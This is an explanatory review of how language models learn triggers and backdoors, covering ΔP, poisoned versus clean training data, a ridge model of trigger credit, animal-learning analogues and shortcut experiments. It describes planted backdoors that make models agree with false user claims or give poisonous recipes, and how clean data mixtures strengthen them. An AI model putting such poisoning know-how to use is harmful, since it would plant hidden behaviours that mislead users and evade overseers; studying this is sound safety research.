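# How language models weight a triggering feature by how well it predicts a behaviour

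## What a trigger is and what makes it predictive

A trigger is a feature of the input that makes a trained model show a particular behaviour. Security researchers study triggers that attackers plant, but ordinary training can also produce triggers that nobody planned. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding dataset whose prompts happen to use unusually formal vocabulary. A model trained on it may come to treat formal language as a request for code. An obvious guess is that a model ties a behaviour to whichever feature best predicts it in the training examples, though this could fail in some cases.

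The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text and other content. Each time the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its internal units act on one another. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training turns the base model into something useful, such as an assistant. One method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a chosen dataset. For an assistant, that dataset consists mostly of prompts paired with model replies. Another method is reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model.

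Murray and colleagues describe how developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour and each with its own accidental patterns of wording and format. For example, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that in the open post-training data for the model Tülu 3, mathematical prompts tend to go with replies containing the words "I hope it is correct", a pattern that presumably nobody intended to teach.

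### Triggers, backdoors and shortcuts

A feature is any checkable property of the input, such as a word, a topic, a LaTeX formula, or a particular system prompt (the instruction a developer places before a conversation). The target behaviour, or trait, is the behaviour whose link to a feature is being studied, such as answering in German.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example of a planted trigger. A small model is fine-tuned to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the reply agrees with the user. After training, the model corrects a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, but agrees with the same user if the message opens with "Quartz ledger:". The phrase is the trigger, and the learned rule, to agree when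 the phrase is present and behave normally otherwise, is a backdoor.

A trigger can be an ordinary topic. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of recipes in which a dish contains a poisonous ingredient if and only if it contains fish or seafood, so their presence perfectly predicts which recipes are harmful. They use "conditional misalignment" to mean misaligned behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training context. Here, a question about a fishing trip would contain such a cue.

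These experiments mix two kinds of training example. Poisoned examples contain the trigger and come from a source chosen to induce the target behaviour, while clean examples have neither the trigger nor the behaviour. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a poisoned prompt opens with "Hey, Michael here" and asks the model to continue a list of numbers. A clean prompt makes the same request in the name of Alice. The replies to Michael come from a teacher model instructed to answer only in German, but they contain only numbers, so the target behaviour is not always visible in a poisoned example's reply.

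A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. The best-known cases come from image recognition. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) recount in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that many image classifiers rely mainly on an object's texture, whereas people rely on its shape. Texture works on most photographs but might fail on a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin is more like an elephant's. In text, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of restaurant reviews filtered so that every positive review mentions the ambiance and no negative one does. A model can then sort the reviews by checking for mentions of ambiance, without learning to tell whether the diner enjoyed the meal. Researchers also call such features spurious, a term Hermann and colleagues treat as largely synonymous with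 shortcut.

Accidental triggers are similar to shortcuts, but Murray and colleagues point to a difference. An image of a cat has a correct label, so texture is clearly the wrong feature to rely on when it leads to a different label. Post-training data shows that a behaviour should occur, but seldom defines exactly when. For example, no one has specified which prompts should get a numbered list. It can therefore be hard to call a feature wrong, and more useful to ask how well it predicts the behaviour.

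### The two-by-two table

Suppose a fine-tuning dataset has 10,000 examples. The behaviour is replying with a numbered list, and the feature is the word "steps" in the prompt.

| | Reply is a numbered list | Reply is not | Total | Rate of lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt contains "steps" | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| Prompt does not | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 | 0.1 |

The simplest measure of the feature's predictive value is the difference between the two rates, written ΔP ("delta P"):

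ΔP = 700/1,000 − 900/9,000 = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6

The measure comes from psychology, and *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions* (Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues, 2025) credits it to Jenkins and Ward. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the behaviour always occurs with the feature and never without it, as with fish and poison in the recipes. At 0, knowing whether the feature is present doesn't help predict the behaviour. A negative value means the behaviour is rarer when the feature is present.

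Whether "steps" predicts a numbered list depends on both rows of the table. Seventy per cent of the "steps" prompts get a list, but if 6,300 of the 9,000 other prompts also got one, the rate without the word would be 0.7 too. ΔP would then be 0, and the word would not help predict a list. Conversely, a feature whose examples show the behaviour only 20% of the time has a ΔP of 0.2 if the behaviour never occurs elsewhere.

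People also make the mistake of judging a cause only by how often it occurs together with the outcome. Psychologists call this the Cell A strategy, after the top-left cell of a two-by-two table of cause and outcome. Barreiro and colleagues gave volunteers the record of a fictitious headache remedy, in which 18 of the 24 patients who took it recovered, and so did 6 of the 8 who did not. Both recovery rates are 75%, so the remedy made no difference. Someone who skims a training set for examples where a phrase and a behaviour coincide is using the same strategy.

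Two cautions apply when the table describes training data. The first is that the behaviour may not be visible in the replies. In the number-list experiment of Clarke and colleagues, no reply contains any German, so the column has to record whether the reply came from the German-speaking teacher. The second is that ΔP over a whole dataset compares examples that may differ in many ways besides the feature. Prompts with "steps", for example, are more often requests for instructions, which suit numbered lists whatever the wording. Predictive value is the difference in rates among otherwise similar examples, so measuring it may require a separate table for each kind of task.

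### When two features always come together

If we delete the bottom row, every prompt in the dataset contains "steps". The rate with the feature is still 0.7, but the rate without it is 0 divided by 0, so ΔP is undefined. The word might be the whole reason for the lists or have no effect on them, and more data of the same kind won't show which.

A model that trains only on the poisoned number lists is in this position. Every prompt in that set names Michael and asks for a list of numbers. The name and the task are confounded features. Because they always occur together, the data doesn't show which of them the behaviour depends on. The examples are consistent with "speak German to Michael", "speak German when continuing number lists", and even "speak German always".

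Filling the empty row helps only if the new examples separate the candidate triggers. Suppose we add 9,000 ordinary English conversations that neither mention Michael nor involve number lists. ΔP for the name is now defined and equals 1, but ΔP for the number task also equals 1, so the two remain confounded. Also adding requests for number lists from Alice separates them, because these examples contain the task without the name or the behaviour. ΔP for the task then falls, while ΔP for the name stays at 1. Clean examples that match the poisoned ones in task and format are called contrastive clean data.

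An experimenter can turn the same knob by degrees. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained a small model with rewards for writing positive text under one condition and negative text otherwise. In one of their tasks each prompt starts with a rating out of ten, and the condition is a rating above six. The word "review" in front of the rating serves as the spurious feature. Prompts then fall into four groups: high rating and "review", "review" alone, high rating alone, and neither. If training uses only prompts with both features or neither, rating and word are perfectly confounded. Cruz and colleagues then let a share p of the training prompts have the word without the high rating, and split the rest evenly between both and neither. The rating predicts the rewarded behaviour perfectly throughout.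 For the word, the table gives

ΔP = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

which is 1 when p is 0 and has dropped to one third when half the prompts carry the word alone. They call p the evidence against the spurious feature. No training prompt has a high rating without the word, so one of the four groups stays empty at every value of p.

### Availability and frequency

Two features can have the same ΔP and still differ in how easily a network picks them up. For example, a dataset might have German replies exactly when the prompt opens with "Michael", and those prompts might, by chance, also be the only ones with an even number of words. The name and the even word count would then have identical tables, with a ΔP of 1 for both. But the name would be easier to pick up, because it appears at the start of the prompt, while detecting an even word count requires counting the words.

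Hermann and colleagues call this second property availability, which is how easily a model can extract a feature from the input and use it, regardless of how well the feature predicts the answer. In images, availability can depend simply on size. A background, for example, can be more available than the bird in front of it because it covers more of the photograph. In their synthetic datasets, they set availability and predictivity separately. They measure predictivity as the probability that a feature on its own indicates the correct one of two equally common labels. In their symmetrical set-up, a predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a ΔP of 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8.

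For language models, Cruz and colleagues measure a related notion, extractability. They train a classifier to detect the feature from the language model's internal representation and compute how many bits it takes to transmit the labels and the classifier together. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs few bits and counts as highly extractable. Extractability, which the two-by-two table does not record, depends on what the model has already learned in pre-training, so the same word may be more available to one model than to another.

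A feature's frequency is the number or share of training examples that contain it, which is separate from how well it predicts the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues made three versions of their recipe dataset, with 10%, 20% and 30% poisonous fish recipes and harmless non-fish recipes for the rest. Fish is three times as common in the last version as in the first, but ΔP is 1 in all three because every fish dish is poisonous and no other dish is. The headache remedy, by contrast, had no predictive value even though three quarters of the patients took it.

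The same number of poisoned examples can also make up different shares of a dataset. Five hundred are 50% of a dataset of 1,000 but 0.5% of a dataset of 100,000. If none of the clean examples has the trigger or the behaviour, ΔP is 1 in both cases. Frequency could still matter to a learner, because a rate of 100% is less reliable when it comes from three examples than when it comes from 3,000.

### A testable question

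To test whether a model's response to a feature rises with the feature's predictive value, one can train copies of the model on datasets that differ only in the feature's ΔP. Each copy then answers the same test questions twice, once with the feature and once without it. The model's response to the feature is the difference between the two rates of the behaviour. A further question is what else affects this response.

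Measuring a trigger's effect requires prompts without the feature, which Clarke and colleagues call control prompts. Backdoor studies often report an attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the behaviour appears. A model that answered every prompt in German would have a perfect attack success rate for "Michael" even though the name had no effect. The result also depends on the test questions. Clarke and colleagues use requests unrelated to number lists, such as "Tell me a short story", so a model that had tied German to the number task would not answer them in German.

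A model trained on the table above might reproduce its rates, giving lists in 70% of replies to prompts containing "steps" and 10% of other replies. It might instead exaggerate the pattern and give a list whenever the word appears. The word might also have no effect until ΔP passes some threshold, or the model might rely on a weaker predictor that is easier to extract.

Theoretical formulas use the counts in the table to predict the weight on each feature. Experiments on shortcuts directly vary how predictive a feature is, usually in classifiers with a known right answer. Backdoor experiments can hold the poisoned examples fixed and change the clean data. Related work studies triggers that are whole system prompts or topics. Researchers also look inside fine-tuned networks for the trace that a trigger leaves in weights and internal activity. Observations of released models are the closest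 to practice, but the investigator did not choose the training data and often cannot see it.

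## Theory: how a learner divides credit between a trigger and its context

Regression is a simple learner whose weights we can calculate directly from the training data. It gives each feature a weight and predicts a behaviour by adding up the weights of the features present in the input. With a single feature and least squares, the weight equals ΔP. With several features and a limit on the size of the weights, a perfectly predictive trigger can get a weight near zero.

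### The weight on a single feature

In the numbered-list example, 70% of prompts containing "steps" got a list, and so did 10% of the other prompts. Write x = 1 for a prompt with the word and x = 0 for one without it, and y = 1 for a list and y = 0 for any other reply. A linear model predicts

predicted y = b₀ + b₁x

The intercept b₀ is the prediction for a prompt without the word, and b₁ is the weight on the word. Least squares chooses both to minimise the sum of the squared errors. The model makes only two different predictions, one for each row of the table, and the single number closest to a group of zeros and ones, in squared error, is their average. So b₀ = 0.1 and b₀ + b₁ = 0.7, which gives

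b₁ = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 = ΔP

Language models instead minimise log loss (cross-entropy), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct output. The simple model that corresponds to this loss is logistic regression. Its weights add up to the log odds of the behaviour, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the behaviour's probability. The odds of a list are 0.7/0.3 with the word "steps" and 0.1/0.9 without it. The first is 21 times the second, so the weight on "steps" is ln 21, or about 3.04.

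Both models reproduce the same two rates, 0.7 and 0.1, but they can rank features differently. A feature that raises a behaviour from 0.1% to 10% has a ΔP of only 0.099, but its log-odds weight is ln 111, about 4.71, larger than the weight on "steps".

This matters when the feature appears in a new kind of prompt. A weight of 3.04 multiplies the odds of a list by 21 wherever it applies. If half of the replies to a test question would be lists anyway, adding "steps" raises the rate to 95%, but if only one in a thousand would be, it raises the rate to just 2%. A model can therefore have learned a substantial weight that has little visible effect on a given set of test questions.

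With several features, least squares weights each one by how much the behaviour changes with it while the others stay fixed. The weight therefore reflects the feature's predictive value, which depends on comparing examples that are otherwise similar. Confounded features vary together, so no such comparison is possible, and least squares fits the data equally well however it divides the credit between them.

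### A trigger that never fails

Planted triggers are usually perfectly reliable. If the behaviour always follows the trigger, its odds are infinite, so no finite weight minimises log loss. For one triggered example, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)), where w is the model's log odds for the behaviour. This loss keeps falling as w grows but never reaches zero.

In practice, two things keep the weight finite. The first is that training stops. Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing the weights in small steps, and here the size of each step is proportional to 1/(1 + e^w), which shrinks quickly as w grows. In the long run, w grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to it.

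The other is regularisation, which is any pressure towards small weights. A common form, weight decay, adds a penalty such as (λ/2)w² to the loss, where λ sets its strength. Suppose that the trigger is the only feature, that n examples contain it, and that the behaviour would have even odds without it. The total loss is then lowest when

n/(1 + e^w) = λw

If n/λ is 10, w is about 1.63 and the behaviour appears in 84% of triggered replies. If n/λ is 100, w is 3.36 and the rate is 97%. At 1,000, w is 5.25 and the rate is 99.5%. The trigger is equally reliable in all three cases, so the differences come only from the number of examples relative to the penalty.

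### A ridge model of clean data

A penalty also determines how a learner divides credit between confounded features. Clarke and colleagues use ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights, to explain how adding clean data might strengthen a backdoor. Their main case is the number lists, with poisoned examples for Michael and clean ones for other users.

The model gives each training example i a number yᵢ, the amount of the trait in its reply relative to the original model (the student before fine-tuning). For the number lists, which contain no German, this is a theoretical quantity. There are two inputs, or regressors: u for the task and v for the trigger. The student fits

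yᵢ = β_task uᵢ + β_trig vᵢ + noise

and minimises the squared error plus λ(β_task² + β_trig²). The coefficients describe changes from the original model, so the equation has no intercept, and the penalty keeps the student close to where it started.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n_p, n_c | Numbers of poisoned and clean examples |
| θ | Expected amount of the trait in a poisoned example; it is 0 in a clean one |
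| φ, s | How strongly the network represents the task and the trigger |
| q | How closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same prompts without the trigger) |
| b_task, b_trig | How much of the trait in a poisoned example the student credits to the task and to the trigger |
| a, c | The penalties on b_task and b_trig |

On a poisoned example, u = φ and v = s, while on a clean example, u = φ√q and v = 0. The credit to each feature is its coefficient times its strength, so b_task = φβ_task and b_trig = sβ_trig. In terms of these credits, the penalty is a·b_task² + c·b_trig², with a = λ/φ² and c = λ/s².

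A strong feature needs only a small coefficient to make a large contribution, so a learner can easily give it credit. Clarke and colleagues assume that the network represents the whole number task much more strongly than a single name, so *a* is much smaller than *c* and the task is more available than the trigger.

Ridge coefficients are linear in y, so we can find their expected values by replacing every y with its expected value. The student then minimises

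n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig)² + q·n_c·b_task² + a·b_task² + c·b_trig²

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The second is the error on the clean examples, which appears whenever the student credits the trait to the task. Since a multiplies the same quantity as q·n_c, the penalty on the task has the same effect as increasing the number of matching clean examples by a. Similarly, c has the same effect as adding c examples in which the trigger appears alone, without the trait.

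Now let r = θ − b_task − b_trig, the part of the trait that the student leaves unexplained. Setting the derivatives with respect to the two credits to zero gives

n_p·r = (a + q·n_c)·b_task = c·b_trig

This expresses both credits in terms of r. Substituting them into θ = r + b_task + b_trig gives

θ = r(1 + n_p/(a + q·n_c) + n_p/c)

Dividing b_trig = n_p·r/c by this expression gives the share of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger:

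L = b_trig/θ = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The tests use ordinary chat questions, which Clarke and colleagues assume contain nothing of the number task. If so, any credit that went to the task has no effect on the replies, and the student shows the fraction L of the trait when Michael's name appears. They also assume that the measured rate of German replies rises with L but doesn't have to equal it.

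For illustration, they set a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and perfectly matched clean data (q = 1), the credit divides as follows.

| Clean examples | Share credited to the task | Share credited to the trigger (L) | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

Without clean data, the student fits the poisoned lists almost perfectly by crediting the task, because this incurs only a small penalty. Once the data include Alice's lists, the same solution predicts the trait where it is absent, and the error grows with each of her lists. Crediting the name instead avoids that error but incurs a larger penalty, so the student accounts for a little less of the trait overall.

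L stays below 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 here, however much clean data we add. With 500 poisoned examples the ceiling is 0.25, and with 50 it is 0.03. If we add only poisoned examples, L can't rise above a/(a + c), which is also about 0.03. Clarke and colleagues found cases where enough poisoned examples transmitted the trait by themselves, which the model does not explain.

The match between the two kinds of data (q) matters as much as the amount of clean data (n_c), because they affect L only through their product. If q is 0.1, for instance, 5,000 clean examples have the same effect as 500 perfectly matched ones. Completely unrelated data (q = 0) does not change L.

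### How the ridge model relates to predictive value

ΔP for the name is 1 whether the dataset includes one of Alice's lists or 100,000, but L rises from 0.03 to 0.76 over that range.

Rewriting the formula explains the gap:

L = 1/(1 + cV), where V = 1/n_p + 1/(a + q·n_c)

Apart from a factor for noise, V has the form of the variance of the difference between two averages, one over n_p examples and the other over a + q·n_c. It measures how uncertain the student is about the trigger's effect. The student starts by assuming that the trigger has no effect and moves towards the observed difference only as far as it has evidence to do so. This is why Clarke and colleagues attribute the effect of clean data to lower variance in the estimate of the trigger's effect.

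The weight on a trigger therefore depends on how predictive the trigger is and on how strong the evidence for this is, which depends on the number of examples in each row of the two-by-two table. The weight also depends on c, since a less available trigger needs stronger evidence.

The assumption that a is much smaller than c matters. With no clean data, 5,000 poisoned examples would give the trigger a share of 0.43 if both penalties were 1,500, and 0.96 if the original values were swapped so that the trigger had the smaller penalty. The ridge model therefore predicts that poisoned data alone has little effect only when the trigger is much less prominent than the task. A first name in front of a long request for numbers plausibly fits that description, but a trigger that takes up an entire system prompt might not.

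### The best mixture at a fixed size

Suppose now that the dataset has a fixed number of examples, N, and that a fraction x of them is poisoned. With no poisoned examples there is no trait to learn, and with nothing else the task takes the credit. The best fraction lies in between. If a is small enough to ignore, L is largest when

1/x + 1/(q(1 − x))

is smallest. The derivative is zero when x² = q(1 − x)², so x = √q(1 − x), and the best fraction is

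x* = √q/(1 + √q)

The best fraction is one half when the clean data is perfectly matched, and it is never higher than that. With q = 0.25 it is one third, because each clean example carries less information about the task, so the student needs more of them.

This gives one way to check the model against data. When Clarke and colleagues varied the poisoned fraction of a set of 30,000 number lists, German replies were most frequent at 30%. The formula puts the peak there only if q is about 0.18, which seems low for clean prompts that make the same kind of request in nearly the same format. But the peak's location varied between repetitions, so this is only weak evidence against the formula.

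### Contingency and blocking in animals

Psychologists studying animal learning faced the question of how credit divides between cues decades earlier. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a cue such as a tone predicts an outcome such as a shock. The traditional view was that learning depends on how often the two occur together. Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, tested whether it depends instead on the difference between the shock rates with and without the tone. ("CS", for conditioned stimulus, is the cue.)

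Rescorla trained rats to press a bar for food and, in separate sessions, exposed them to tones and shocks. He then measured how much the tone made them stop pressing. In his first experiment, one group received shocks at random, equally often with and without the tone. A second group received the same shocks during the tone but none outside it. Only the second group came to fear the tone, although both groups received the same number of shocks during it on average.

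A second experiment with eighty rats varied both probabilities. In one group, the chance of a shock in a two-minute interval was 0.1 during the tone and 0 otherwise. In another, it was 0.4 at all times. Each rat heard 60 tones, so rats in the first group received about 6 shocks each during tones, and rats in the second about 24. The first group still showed much more fear of the tone. Its ΔP was 0.1, while the second group's was 0. When Rescorla held the shock rate during the tone constant, fear fell as the rate outside the tone rose.

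ΔP alone cannot account for a result that Leon Kamin described in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, a paper for a 1967 symposium. Kamin measured fear by a suppression ratio, which is near 0 when a rat stops pressing a lever during the cue and 0.5 when the cue makes no difference. One group of rats received eight shocks, each after a light and a noise together. When Kamin tested the light alone, their median ratio was 0.05. Another group first received 16 shocks after the noise alone, then went through the same eight trials with both cues. Their ratio for the light was 0.45. Rats that had never received a shock with the light scored 0.44, so the eight trials had taught the second group almost nothing about the light.

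Psychologists call this effect blocking. The rats had seen the light, because they pressed slightly more when it first joined the noise, before they could have learned what followed it. Kamin suggested that the light was redundant, because the noise already predicted the shock.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed a rule in which an animal learns only from the error in its expectation. Navarro, in *RW1972*, sets out the equations. Each cue i has an associative strength Vᵢ, and the animal's expectation on a trial is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. After the trial, every cue that was present changes by

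ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(R − ΣV)

Here αᵢ is the salience of the cue, β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and ΣV is the expectation. R is the strength the outcome can support, which we can set to 1 when the outcome occurs and 0 when it does not.

Blocking follows directly. After the first stage of Kamin's experiment, the noise has a strength near 1, so the expectation is already almost correct when the light appears. The error is therefore close to zero, and the light gains almost no strength.

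The rule explains Rescorla's results by including the surroundings among the cues. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Summary* describes background stimuli as acquiring strength and affecting conditioning to the tone as any other cue would. If β is the same for both outcomes, the strengths stop changing on average when the background's strength equals the shock rate without the tone, and the sum of the background's and tone's strengths equals the shock rate with it. The tone's strength is then the difference between the two rates, or ΔP. This is the least-squares result from the beginning of the section, with the background as the intercept.

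To apply the rule to the number lists, we treat the task and the name as cues and the trait as the outcome. We set αβ to 0.3 for the task and 0.01 for the name, making the task 30 times as salient. After the first poisoned example, their strengths are 0.30 and 0.01. The error on the second example is 0.69, so the task gains another 0.21 and the name only 0.007. Learning stops when the strengths add up to 1, with the task at 0.97 and the name at 0.03.

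A clean example now presents the task without the trait. The learner expects 0.97 and the outcome is 0, so the task's weight falls by 0.29 to 0.68. On the next poisoned example, the two cues together predict only 0.71, and the error raises the name's weight by about 0.003. If poisoned and clean examples keep alternating, the name's weight reaches 0.5 after about 113 pairs and 0.95 after 500.

The starting value of 0.03 is the same as in the ridge model because the two models are closely related. *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* notes that connectionist models, the forerunners of today's neural networks, are often equivalent to Rescorla–Wagner through their use of the Widrow–Hoff delta rule, which is gradient descent on squared error, one example at a time. A feature of strength φ gains credit under this rule at a rate proportional to φ². The ratio of the two saliences is therefore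 φ²/s², which is also c/a, and both examples set it to 30.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule also differs from the ridge model in two ways. It has no penalty, so with enough alternation the name eventually gets all the credit, whereas the ridge model's penalty keeps L below its ceiling. The rule's result depends on the order of the examples as well as which ones are in the dataset, while the ridge solution depends only on the latter. Kamin found that presenting the noise without shock eliminated blocking if done before the trials with both cues, but not if done after them. The Rescorla–Wagner rule accounts for this because it does not change the strength of an absent cue.

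This suggests a test for language models. If training mixes poisoned and clean examples, both accounts predict that the clean data strengthens the trigger's association with the behaviour. If all the clean data comes in a later stage with no poisoned examples, the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts that it weakens the task's association with the behaviour and leaves the trigger's unchanged.

Researchers have applied the rule well beyond animal learning. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) lists applications to verbal learning, category learning and human judgments of correlation, among others. The rule's success in so many fields makes it a natural candidate for describing neural networks, but is little evidence that they follow it.

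### Gradient starvation

Neural networks trained with log loss show a similar competition. When a network gives the correct answer probability p, the learning signal from that example is proportional to 1 − p. A classifier that starts by guessing between two answers has p = 0.5. Once one feature adds log odds of 4 towards the correct answer, p rises to 0.982 and the signal falls from 0.5 to 0.018. Even if a second feature in the same examples is just as predictive, it now receives only about 1/28 of the initial signal.

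*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) analysed a simplified network trained on data in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only some of them. It showed that the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one, an effect it named gradient starvation.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) gives a more general definition, in which feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger in the data reduces the trained network's response to feature 2. The paper proves that, for log loss with weight decay, this happens when the two features share training examples to some degree and feature 1 is the stronger.

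The proof covers classification with two labels, two features and a small amount of coupling. It also assumes the network is so wide that training barely changes its internal features, which makes its output approximately linear in its weights. The "features" in the proof are directions in that linear approximation, and a word such as "Michael" need not correspond to one of them.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the effect in a small experiment, training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. At first, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary using both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes by a narrow margin. The network now did not use the vertical coordinate, even though that coordinate still carried information about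 the classes. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

They did restore a balance by penalising large outputs instead of large weights, which stops any one feature from making the network extremely confident. But confidence may not be the whole explanation, because *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) found in an analysis of linear networks that features shared by most of the data can stay dominant even under such a penalty.

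Contrastive clean data would counteract starvation in a different way. A network that ties German to the number task gets Michael's lists right but Alice's wrong. The more confidently it predicts German for Alice's lists, the larger the learning signal from them, and this signal lowers the weight on the task. The network then predicts German less strongly on the poisoned examples, so the name starts to receive a learning signal again.

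### Weight on features that add nothing

The penalty can reduce the weight on a trigger that predicts the trait, and it can also give weight to a feature that predicts nothing once the others are known. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study the second case in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, where the label depends only on a core feature but a spurious feature correlates with it.

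One of their examples uses handwritten zeros and ones, with most zeros in blue and most ones in red. The digit and the colour can each be coded as +1 or −1. If the correlation between them is 0.9 and the two digits are equally common, 95% of red images show a one but only 5% of blue images do, which gives colour a ΔP of 0.9. Among otherwise similar examples, in this case images of the same digit, colour has zero predictive value for the label.

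With ample data, ridge regression finds the weights on digit and colour from two equations:

(1 + λ)·w_digit + 0.9·w_colour = 1

0.9·w_digit + (1 + λ)·w_colour = 0.9

With no penalty, the solution is 1 for the digit and 0 for the colour, so the weights follow predictive value exactly. With λ = 0.1, the digit gets 0.725 and the colour gets 0.225. Splitting the credit between two features that usually agree makes the fit slightly worse, but it allows smaller weights, which reduces the penalty by more. Very large penalties shrink the colour's weight again, along with the digit's.

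Bombari and Mondelli prove versions of this for data with many dimensions and random noise. They measure reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one and checking whether the output still varies with the original label. On average, regression shows no reliance without a penalty and some reliance with one. They also prove that the penalty with the lowest error on new data from the same source lies in a range where reliance is positive and still increases as the penalty grows. A developer who tunes the penalty on ordinary held-out examples would therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the spurious feature, because the correlation holds in those examples too.

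The analysis extends to a simple kind of network with random, fixed internal features and a trained output layer. Such a network acts like ridge regression with a penalty that depends on how many more parameters than examples it has, so a penalty may apply even if nobody added one.

In Clarke and colleagues' model, the number task plays the same role as the colour. It has no true effect on the trait, but without clean data the student attributes 96% of the trait to it. In both cases, a penalised learner gives weight to a feature because using it adds little to the penalty and it usually occurs with the feature that matters.

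### What these models can establish

In the ridge model, a preference for small weights and a difference in availability are enough for clean data to strengthen a trigger. Neither is specific to language models. The Rescorla–Wagner rule produces the same rise without a penalty on weights, and gradient starvation may produce a similar one as the signal from log loss shrinks. Observing the rise in a language model therefore does not show which of these mechanisms, if any, caused it.

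Nobody has measured a, c or q in a network, and Clarke and colleagues chose their values of a and c to illustrate the shape of the curves. With three adjustable numbers, the formula can fit many curves of this general shape. The formula would be more convincing if someone set the numbers from one experiment and used them to predict the results of another.

All of these models also start with predefined features, in columns labelled "task" and "trigger". A language model has to learn its own features, and may represent "Michael" together with other names, or number lists together with other requests for a fixed format. The ridge model also leaves out details of training that affect the result. In the number-list experiments, replacing the AdamW optimiser with plain gradient descent eliminated the German replies.

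## Experiments that vary how reliably a shortcut predicts the label

To test whether networks weight features by predictive value, researchers train the same kind of network on datasets in which they control how reliably each feature predicts the label, then compare the results. Most of these experiments predate 2025 and use binary classifiers. They show that a network uses a shortcut more when it is more reliable, but that an easily extracted shortcut can outweigh a more reliable feature.

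### Two features with known reliability

Hermann and colleagues ran the most systematic of these experiments. Each example in their synthetic datasets has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, centred on +μ when the label is +1 and on −μ when it is −1. The number's sign therefore predicts the label, and a larger μ makes it more reliable. The core feature has a μ of 1.28, so its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The shortcut's reliability varies from 50%, which is chance, to 90%.

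The network never receives these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c

Here z_s and z_c are the hidden numbers for the shortcut and the core feature, and w_s and w_c are random directions that stay fixed throughout a dataset. The ratio α_s/α_c sets how available the shortcut is relative to the core feature. At the highest ratio, 64, almost all the variation in the input comes from the shortcut. A network could still recover the core feature exactly, because the input contains nothing else that could hide it. The ratio therefore changes availability without changing how much information the input contains about the label.

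### Comparing a network with an optimal classifier

Using the shortcut is not always a mistake, since a second clue can improve on the first. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with an optimal classifier, which they find by linear discriminant analysis. This method gives each feature the weight that makes the best use of it alongside the other. In the main experiments, the two hidden numbers have a covariance of 0.6 among examples with the same label, so their errors partly overlap. The best weights are then proportional to

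- μ_s − 0.6μ_c for the shortcut
- μ_c − 0.6μ_s for the core feature

If both features are 90% reliable, the weights are equal. If the shortcut is 85% reliable, its μ is 1.04, and the weights are 0.27 for the shortcut and 0.66 for the core feature. At a reliability of about 78%, the best weight on the shortcut is zero. The shortcut alone would still beat chance easily, but among examples with the same core value it no longer helps predict the label. (Below 78% the best weight is negative, because the shortcut is then most useful for cancelling the errors it shares with the core feature.)

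To find out what a trained network does, Hermann and colleagues test it on 900 points that cover all combinations of low and high values of the two features. Writing ŷ for the network's decision, coded as 0 or 1, and n for the number of test points, they define

reliance = (2/n)·(|Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)|)

Reliance is 1 for a classifier that follows only the shortcut, −1 for one that follows only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's. With an 85% reliable shortcut, the optimal classifier's reliance works out to about −0.67, so a network that used both features equally would have a bias of about 0.67.

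### When the less reliable feature wins

The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 units. Each unit applied a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. When both features were 90% reliable, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was less reliable than the core feature, they still relied more on the shortcut if it was available enough.

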